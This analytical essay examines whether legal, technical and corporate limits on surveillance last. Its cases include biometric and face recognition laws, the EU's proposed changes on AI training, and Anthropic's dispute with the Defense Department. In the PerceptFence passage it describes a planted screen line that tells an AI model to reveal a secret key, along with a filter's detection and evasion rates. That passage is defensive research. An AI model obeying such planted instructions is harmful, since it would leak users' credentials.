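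But employers gave up the polygraph fairly easily because it was unreliable and they had substitutes. Many turned to written honesty questionnaires, which the Act does not cover. The Act preserved a limit on one method of testing workers' honesty without limiting honesty tests in general.

### Illinois and the companies that stay away

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, before face recognition was common in consumer products. A company must get a person's written consent before collecting a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of the face, hand or eye. People can sue for up to $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

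The best evidence that such laws work is that companies withhold features where the laws apply. When Amazon prepared to add face recognition to Ring doorbells in late 2025, it told reporters that it would not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, according to *Legal Case Against Ring's Face Recognition Feature* (2025) by EFF, a digital rights group that opposes the feature. A customer of Wyze, another camera maker, complained on the company's forum that Wyze blocked a similar feature in those places and in Quebec (*Friendly Faces*).

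Ring's decision is unusually informative because the same product faced different laws in different places. The places Amazon named don't quite match those where individuals can sue. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Texas law, but Google paid $1.375 billion and Meta $1.4 billion to settle cases there. Washington State has never enforced its 2017 biometric law, and in 2023 it passed a stronger one that lets individuals sue, yet Amazon did not name Washington. When EFF (2025) asked whether Ring would offer the feature there, Amazon replied only that it expected customers to follow the law. A record of expensive enforcement seems to have mattered more to Amazon than who can bring a case.

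In Illinois, the size of the potential penalties led the legislature to reduce them. In 2023, the state's highest court held in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle that every scan is a separate violation. A worker who clocks in and out with a fingerprint 250 days a year is scanned 500 times, and could therefore seek up to $500,000 for a single year, even for negligent violations. The court recognized the danger of "annihilative liability" but left the problem to the legislature. In August 2024, Illinois changed the law so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation, which reduces that worker's maximum to $1,000. In April 2026, a federal appeals court applied this limit to cases begun before the change.

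Legislators had a new reason to act, because penalties had grown far out of proportion to the harm, so this was not simply erosion. But the spread of scanning contributed, since every additional scan increased what companies could owe and how much they gained from changing the law. The duty to get consent stayed the same, and a million people scanned without consent could still claim $1 billion, at $1,000 each. The reduced penalties were evidently still a deterrent, since Amazon kept its feature out of Illinois more than a year after the change.

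### Police face recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition, as Mehrotra (2019) reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*. About two dozen other cities had followed by 2024, according to *5 Years After San Francisco Banned Face Recognition* (2024).

San Francisco's voters loosened the rules in March 2024 by approving Proposition E. The measure lets police try new surveillance technology for a year without the approval that the 2019 law required, according to EFF (2024). It left the ban in place, but the City Attorney's office said it would create a loophole for face recognition, Mission Local (2024) reported. Supporters argued that oversight was delaying the police (KQED's *Proposition E*), not that people had got used to surveillance.

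Virginia reversed itself faster. In 2021, it barred local police from using face recognition unless the legislature specifically authorized it. The next year, the legislature authorized it for purposes such as identifying suspects, victims and missing people, and required police to use software that had scored at least 98% in a federal accuracy test. It did not allow police to track people live in public. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation* still lists Virginia among the states that forbid live face recognition by police.

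New Orleans is the most troubling case because its police had been using face recognition for years before it became legal, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The city banned the technology in 2020. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the city council voted 4–2 to let police request it when investigating violent crimes, according to POLICE Magazine (2022). The new ordinance still forbade them to use it as a "surveillance tool".

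Some officers then began receiving live alerts from Project NOLA, a private network of more than 5,000 cameras, some of which can match passing faces against a watch list. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) reports that the arrangement stayed secret for two years and contributed to dozens of arrests. The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they probably broke the 2022 ordinance. She then asked the council to legalize them. Citing a terrorist attack and a jail escape, she said, "We have seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert" (Biometric Update, *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*).

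The council considered her request but never passed an ordinance, so the written limit stayed in place, but the practice apparently continued. Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes emails showing that officers were still sending photos to Project NOLA in November 2025. When a researcher complained, the police department replied that these requests were not a "use" of face recognition and dismissed the complaint. The department was judging its own compliance, and a ban does little under that arrangement.

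American limits on live face recognition have held better than limits on searching for a match to a suspect's photo. Tampa's police tried live scanning in 2001 and identified no one in their database. Chicago and Detroit later invested in similar systems but never switched them on, apparently because they realized how much opposition they would face. Stanley found only three small places that had used live scanning on the street before New Orleans, and two of them soon backed off. Most cities had no law against it, so public opposition and the technology's early failures may have done more than any statute to limit its use.

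### Europe's limits on live face recognition

The EU wrote the same distinction into its AI Act. Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for specific missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes.

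Even then, police need authorization from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. Police cannot use the exceptions until their country's parliament passes a law allowing them.

This requirement protects people in countries that pass no such law, but it also makes the ban easier to loosen. Changing the Act would require a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, whereas a single national parliament can allow the exceptions in its own country, perhaps soon after an attack. The exceptions for terrorism and serious crime cover the situations where the public is most likely to accept live scanning, and once the cameras are in place, wider use adds little expense.

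In June 2026, the European Parliament approved changes to the Act that it described as preserving the main provisions (European Parliament's *AI Act*, 2026). But the ban has applied for less than two years, so its survival through one revision does not yet prove much.

### Europe's proposed changes on AI training

The GDPR, Europe's general privacy law, may soon change more. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend it and several other laws. One new article would say that companies may rely on their "legitimate interests" when they use personal data to develop or run AI, so they would not need people's consent.

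This is not law as of December 2026. The Council agreed its position on October 21. Parliament is likely to settle its own in February 2027, and the two can start negotiating only after that (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). In October, the camps in Parliament were still far apart (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

Supporters say the package would help European companies compete. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister who spoke for the Council, said it would lower compliance costs and encourage innovation. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that backers expect the whole package to save €5 billion by 2029. Another argument for it is legal certainty. Cornelißen points out that AI companies often rely on legitimate interests already, although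 the legality of doing so is disputed.

The privacy group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues in *AI* (2026) that companies could use decades of old chats and posts, including data about people who were never their customers. It thinks the largest American companies would benefit most because they hold the most data. A coalition that includes the French human rights league LDH made a similar appeal to European legislators in November (LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

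The two sides disagree partly about what the article would do. According to noyb, companies would no longer have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, because the company's interests would be presumed to outweigh theirs. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes the article more cautiously as keeping the present legal basis, including a right to object. If courts adopt this milder reading, the article would add little to current law. The EU's data protection authorities called the provision unnecessary in February because companies can already rely on legitimate interests in some cases (EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

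The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, which would have required a company to stop using someone's data for AI on request. The Council replaced this with the GDPR's ordinary right to object, under which a company can sometimes continue despite the objection, as Soares explains. Even an unconditional right would do little for someone who doesn't know that smart glasses have filmed them.

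But the Council also rejected one major loosening, the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. Under that proposal, data without names would no longer have counted as personal for a company that could not work out whose it was. The data protection authorities had strongly opposed the change.

The training proposal is a fairly clear example of law following practice. Companies trained AI models on personal data under a disputed reading of the GDPR, and the amendment would settle much of the dispute in their favor. Supporters argue for the change on grounds of competitiveness and legal certainty, not because such training is common, so whether it would be erosion depends on whether those reasons are good enough.

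### Which rules lasted

| Rule | What it limits | Who can enforce it | Who can loosen it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California wiretap law (1967) | Listening or recording without consent | Victims and prosecutors | State legislature | In force, with new suits over AI |
| US polygraph law (1988) | Lie-detector tests by private employers | Workers and the Labor Department | Congress | In force |
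| Illinois biometric law (2008) | Collecting biometric data without consent | Anyone whose data a company takes | State legislature | Consent rule in force, damages cut |
| San Francisco ban (2019) | Face recognition by city departments | Residents, but without damages | City supervisors or voters | Loosened within five years |
| New Orleans ban (2020) | Face recognition by police | Mainly the city itself | City council | Loosened within two years |
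| Virginia ban (2021) | Face recognition by local police | Mainly the state itself | State legislature | Loosened within about a year |
| GDPR rules on AI training (2018) | Use of personal data | Individuals and regulators | EU lawmakers | Loosening proposed |
| EU AI Act ban (2025) | Live face recognition by police | Courts and national authorities | EU lawmakers, or national parliaments for the exceptions | In force, but new |

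Individuals can sue for damages under the three oldest rules, which supports the idea that private lawsuits help a rule last. A plaintiff does not need a mayor or police chief to agree that the rule still matters, and lawyers who can earn fees have a reason to apply an old statute to a new product. But Europeans can also claim damages under the GDPR, and legislators may loosen it anyway. San Francisco let residents sue for a court order. Activists did so in 2020 over police use of a business district's cameras, but they lost. Lawsuits seem better at making companies obey a rule than at protecting it from amendment, and in Illinois they prompted the amendment.

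The idea that a ban has to come before the technology spreads is less well supported. Congress restricted lie detectors after millions of tests, and San Francisco loosened its rules despite being the first American city to ban face recognition. New York may be another exception. Lane (2026) reports in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* that by August 2026 a majority of the city council backed a bill to stop businesses from scanning customers' faces, although many stores already did so. Acting early probably helps in a more limited way, because few people in Illinois will campaign for a doorbell feature they have never had, though the Wyze customer was advised to lobby politicians for one.

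The cases best fit the idea that rules last when no government agency depends on the practice they restrict. The three lasting American laws mostly restrict private parties and allow exceptions for the government. The polygraph law exempts public employers, and federal intelligence agencies still test their applicants. Congress banned private wiretapping in the same 1968 law that let police wiretap with a court order. The Illinois law does not apply to state and local agencies. All three loosened American bans restricted the police, who could argue that the rules were preventing arrests. In New Orleans, the chief supported her request with results from alerts that she thought had probably been illegal.

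Businesses can also come to depend on a practice and press for looser rules, as they have over damages in Illinois and AI training in Europe. An agency may have an advantage over them because it can point to public safety and often helps enforce the rule it wants to change.

Chance could produce a pattern this neat more easily than it seems. Suppose that three of the six American rules in the table lasted and three did not, for reasons unrelated to whom they restrict. There would still be a one in 20 chance that the three restricting private parties were exactly the three that lasted. But the lasting rules also differ from the others in that they are older, none is a city ordinance, and all offer damages. If someone checked four unrelated features, each shared by three of the six rules, the chance that at least one would match the outcomes perfectly is almost one in five.

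The choice of cases also weakens the evidence. The wiretap laws were included because they survived long enough for people to use them against AI, while a privacy law repealed in 1975 would be easy to miss. The face recognition bans were included because their reversals made news. A fairer test would follow all roughly two dozen city bans from the start and compare how many lasted where residents could claim damages, where police had already used the technology, and where crime rose.

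## Technical design and developers' commitments as anchors

A company can limit monitoring quickly, without waiting for a legislature, by building products that collect less or by promising to refuse certain uses. In December 2023, Google announced that it would move users' location histories onto their own phones, two and a half years before the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* on police access to them. But a company can often reverse its decision just as quickly, so the strength of these anchors depends heavily on who can undo them.

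### Data that stays on the phone

The police in Midlothian had no suspect, so they needed one database covering everyone who might have been near the credit union. Google had one because phones sent their locations to its servers. Each user's location history now stays on their phone, so a geofence warrant directed at Google will return no location data, as Justice Alito noted and the UNC School of Government agrees.

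Police can still get a warrant for a suspect's phone and may find a record of his movements there, but they have to suspect him first. The design prevents searches of a whole crowd but still allows ordinary investigations. Its protection also doesn't depend on what people expect. A judge in 2040 who considers location tracking normal still couldn't make Google hand over records it doesn't have. Congress could require companies to keep such records, as it did with banks in 1970, but it would have to do so openly.

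The main limit is that Google moved only its own copy of the location histories. Phone carriers and app makers such as Starbucks still have their own location records. Starbucks lets customers refuse to share their location but warns that some of its services may not work properly without it. If a robber bought coffee on the way, Starbucks might have a record of his location even though Google does not. Police would have to guess which apps he used, and each company has data on fewer people than Google did, so the search is harder but still possible. Google could also start collecting the histories again through a software update.

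AI agents are harder to build this way. The most capable models run on their providers' servers, so whatever the agent needs to read usually has to leave the user's device.

### Filters between the sensor and the model

If the data has to leave, a filter can remove the sensitive parts first. Negi and Beshane (2026) propose one in *PerceptFence* for AI assistants that watch a shared screen. Suppose a programmer asks for help while her screen shows a support ticket, a secret key to her company's systems, and a planted line telling the assistant to reveal the key. The filter would let the ticket through but replace the key and the planted line with placeholders before the model saw them. A second check would keep the key out of the assistant's memory, and a third would block any answer that contained it.

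Such a filter follows fixed rules, so it would keep working even if the model's own privacy standards drifted in training. The researchers tested the text-removal component on 480 artificial screens like those programmers share when they need support. They blurred the images to imitate video compression and had software read the text. Of the 968 secrets and personal details that were still legible, PerceptFence removed 889, or 92%. Presidio, a Microsoft tool for removing personal details, removed 58%, and gitleaks, a scanner for leaked keys, removed 18%.

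Even at 92%, if the misses are independent, someone whose screen shows 20 secrets a day has about an 82% chance of exposing at least one. Deliberate disguises are a bigger problem. In a separate test with 9,600 disguised items, PerceptFence caught 83% of the personal numbers it was built to recognize but only 15% of everything else, compared with 24% for Presidio. The protection also makes the assistant less useful. On three types of screen that the researchers had held back for the final test, the filter removed 97% of the secrets but also about a quarter of the words the assistant needed for its task.

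A filter like this detects types of content but uses little information about the setting. It can detect a key by its format, but it would probably miss a friend's remark about chemotherapy, which contains no suspicious string of characters and is sensitive mainly because of who wrote it to whom. Negi and Beshane acknowledge that their categories only approximate Nissenbaum's theory.

PerceptFence is also a prototype that has not run on live screens. The design includes a lock to stop a user from weakening the policy, but the researchers have not built it. If an employer holds the key to that lock, the filter protects the company's passwords but may not protect an employee's private messages.

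Google's new smart glasses, which go on sale on December 10, 2026, from $395, will block bystanders' faces whenever the wearer uses Gemini, Google's AI model, according to Stinson (2026) in *Google's Smart Glasses Could Fix A Major Privacy Issue For The Public*. Google also says that it will not keep images from the camera in the wearer's Gemini history, train AI on them or use them to choose ads. These measures protect bystanders better than a recording light does, because a man on a train whose picture is taken while someone translates a poster would benefit without having to notice the glasses or object to them.

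But the blocking applies only to questions put to Gemini. A wearer who wants to identify the man could presumably take an ordinary photo and upload it to another company's face search. Even with his face hidden, his voice, clothes or name badge could identify him. The man has no control over the filter, and Google could narrow it in a software update. Google would have a commercial reason to do so if customers began asking their glasses to remind them of people's names.

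### A promise tied to prevailing norms

Google has withdrawn one promise about surveillance. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analyzed drone video, the company published AI principles that pledged not to pursue several uses of AI, including surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In February 2025 it dropped the pledge, along with one about weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They did not argue that surveillance had become normal, so the withdrawal is not direct evidence that limits loosen as surveillance becomes routine.

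The pledge was weak even while it was in force, because what it forbade depended on current norms. If a city asked Google for software to recognize faces at its railway stations when hardly any democracy did this, the pledge would seem to forbid the sale. If 30 countries were doing it ten years later, Google could sell the same software without changing its principles. The *Katz* test has the same problem, but under the pledge the company judged its own case and nobody could appeal.

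It is also unclear which norms the pledge refers to. Governments disagree sharply about surveillance, and many practice forms of it that they condemn in others, so a company could cite either what states say or what they do as the norm. Such a pledge could also become stricter, for example if other countries copied the EU's limits on live face recognition, but a company that earns money from surveillance has little reason to be the first to notice such a change.

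The principles that replaced the pledge refer to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". This standard also depends on what is widely accepted, although human rights treaties have a written text that changes slowly. A promise not to sell live face recognition to police would have been a much better anchor, because outsiders could have checked whether it was kept.

### What the model documents fix

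Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should behave, and these contain limits on surveillance too. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 has a few absolute rules that Claude should follow no matter what a user or business customer asks. None is specifically about surveillance. The closest forbids helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, which would cover helping a secret police force in a coup but not helping a landlord track his tenants. For most requests, Claude has to weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance alongside many other values.

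OpenAI's Model Spec, as of late 2025, listed mass surveillance among the severe harms that its models should never facilitate, in any deployment. Its rules for everyday requests were less strict and depended on context. For example, a model could give out a public official's office number but not their personal number, which carries a high expectation of privacy.

| Limit | Developer | What the limit depends on |
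|---|---|---|
| No help in seizing extreme, illegitimate power | Anthropic | Nothing outside the rule, though Claude has to judge what is illegitimate |
| No help for businesses that illegally collect their users' data | Anthropic | Privacy law; the business cannot waive it |
| Weigh privacy against other values | Anthropic | Claude's judgment of the case |
| No mass surveillance | OpenAI | What counts as "mass surveillance" |
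| No disclosure of private information about people | OpenAI | Context and expectations of privacy |

The last limit could loosen most easily. If people come to expect that anyone can find a personal phone number, a model that follows the rule faithfully will start giving numbers out. A business customer can't override the rule about illegal data collection, but that rule changes with the law, so it would have loosened in Illinois if the legislature had repealed the state's biometric law.

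Anthropic's constitution partly anticipates this. It warns that existing laws may fail to prevent abuses of power by people with highly capable AI, and says Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. This gives the model a reference point other than current practice. But it also asks an AI system to decide when the law is inadequate, which many people would find more worrying than the gap in the law. Both companies can revise their documents at any time and have done so before. The documents are public, so readers can at least compare versions.

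### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the US government tested one of these limits. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. It later got its own version, Claude Gov, under terms that allowed much more than the public ones, including the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Those terms still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept.

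In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every AI contract the department signs. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the bans. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

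The department argued publicly that the ban on surveillance was unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department also objected in principle to a company limiting what the military may lawfully do. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. If so, that is a serious practical objection, because a commander may not have time to phone a company. Thayer (2026) made a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that nobody can plan military operations around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the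 administration.

Anthropic replied that legality was too weak a limit. It argued that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, supported Anthropic with a brief describing how much data the department and other agencies already collect and what AI could do with it.

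The department could honestly say that it was obeying the law while Anthropic honestly called the same work mass surveillance. For example, an agency might buy location data on a million Americans from a broker. Its lawyers might well approve the purchase, because *Chatrie* did not settle whether it requires a warrant. Until recently, analysts could have studied only a few hundred of those people closely. With Claude, the agency could have a summary of each person's habits, friends and doctors within days.

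A clause allowing all lawful uses therefore ties the limit to surveillance law, so the limit can shift when that law follows practice. Anthropic's ban would have stayed the same if courts had loosened the law. The department still has a point about who should decide, because voters can remove a president who abuses surveillance but not Amodei, and a company that sets its own limit can also drop it.

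### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. She found the claims of a security threat hard to believe, partly because Hegseth had threatened days earlier to treat Claude as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael had also written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. But she noted that the department is free to choose another supplier.

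On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the department under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The evidence for this fear was thin. Both sides agreed that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the department has it, and the department tests each new model before using it. According to Fortune (2026), government lawyers replied that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them. That is a fair worry about the next version of Claude, which Anthropic would train, but it applies equally to every other company's models. In Lin's court, the government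 conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than those models.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

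The department had planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August but took until about October because Claude was built into so many systems, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026) in *미 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. It has also expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Palantir, a major military software supplier, said the change had no operational impact, though he had an interest in saying so because Palantir's own system had used Claude.

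### How much a contract term can hold

Anthropic kept its ban on mass surveillance despite the expense. Its agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million, and it told the appeals court that canceled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Google dropped its pledge without facing any comparable threat. So a developer's commitment can survive strong pressure, at least for a while, if its leaders care enough about it.

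But the ban restricted only the department's use of Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. This is close to arguing that a limit is unreasonable because nobody else insists on it. A customer can buy elsewhere unless every supplier refuses the same use. A shared refusal would work almost like a law, but competition gives each supplier a reason to give in first.

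OpenAI's ban on mass surveillance could in theory be as effective as Anthropic's. Since Hegseth requires wording about lawful use in every AI contract, the result depends on what the two companies' agreements contain and who interprets them. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department "safety theater", but he was criticizing a competitor on the day it announced a deal with the customer Anthropic had just lost.

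Anthropic also had no way to check whether the department was keeping to the ban. Judge Lin's order explains that the limit was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude or block a request. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an analyst had used Claude to profile a million Americans, the company would probably have found out through news reports.

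More technical control would make the term easier to enforce, but it would also make the department's fear more reasonable. A supplier that can block forbidden searches could also block a permitted one by mistake, perhaps during a battle. An independent inspector with access to the risk scores might avoid this, since they could report violations but not interrupt anything. But the department would have to agree to such an inspector, and it had rejected even a limit that Anthropic couldn't enforce.

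The courts may affect future commitments more than the lost contract does. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A company can work out whether it can afford to lose one customer by refusing, but if it also risks a label that scares away others, its board will find it much harder to keep a promise about surveillance, especially when its competitors have made none.
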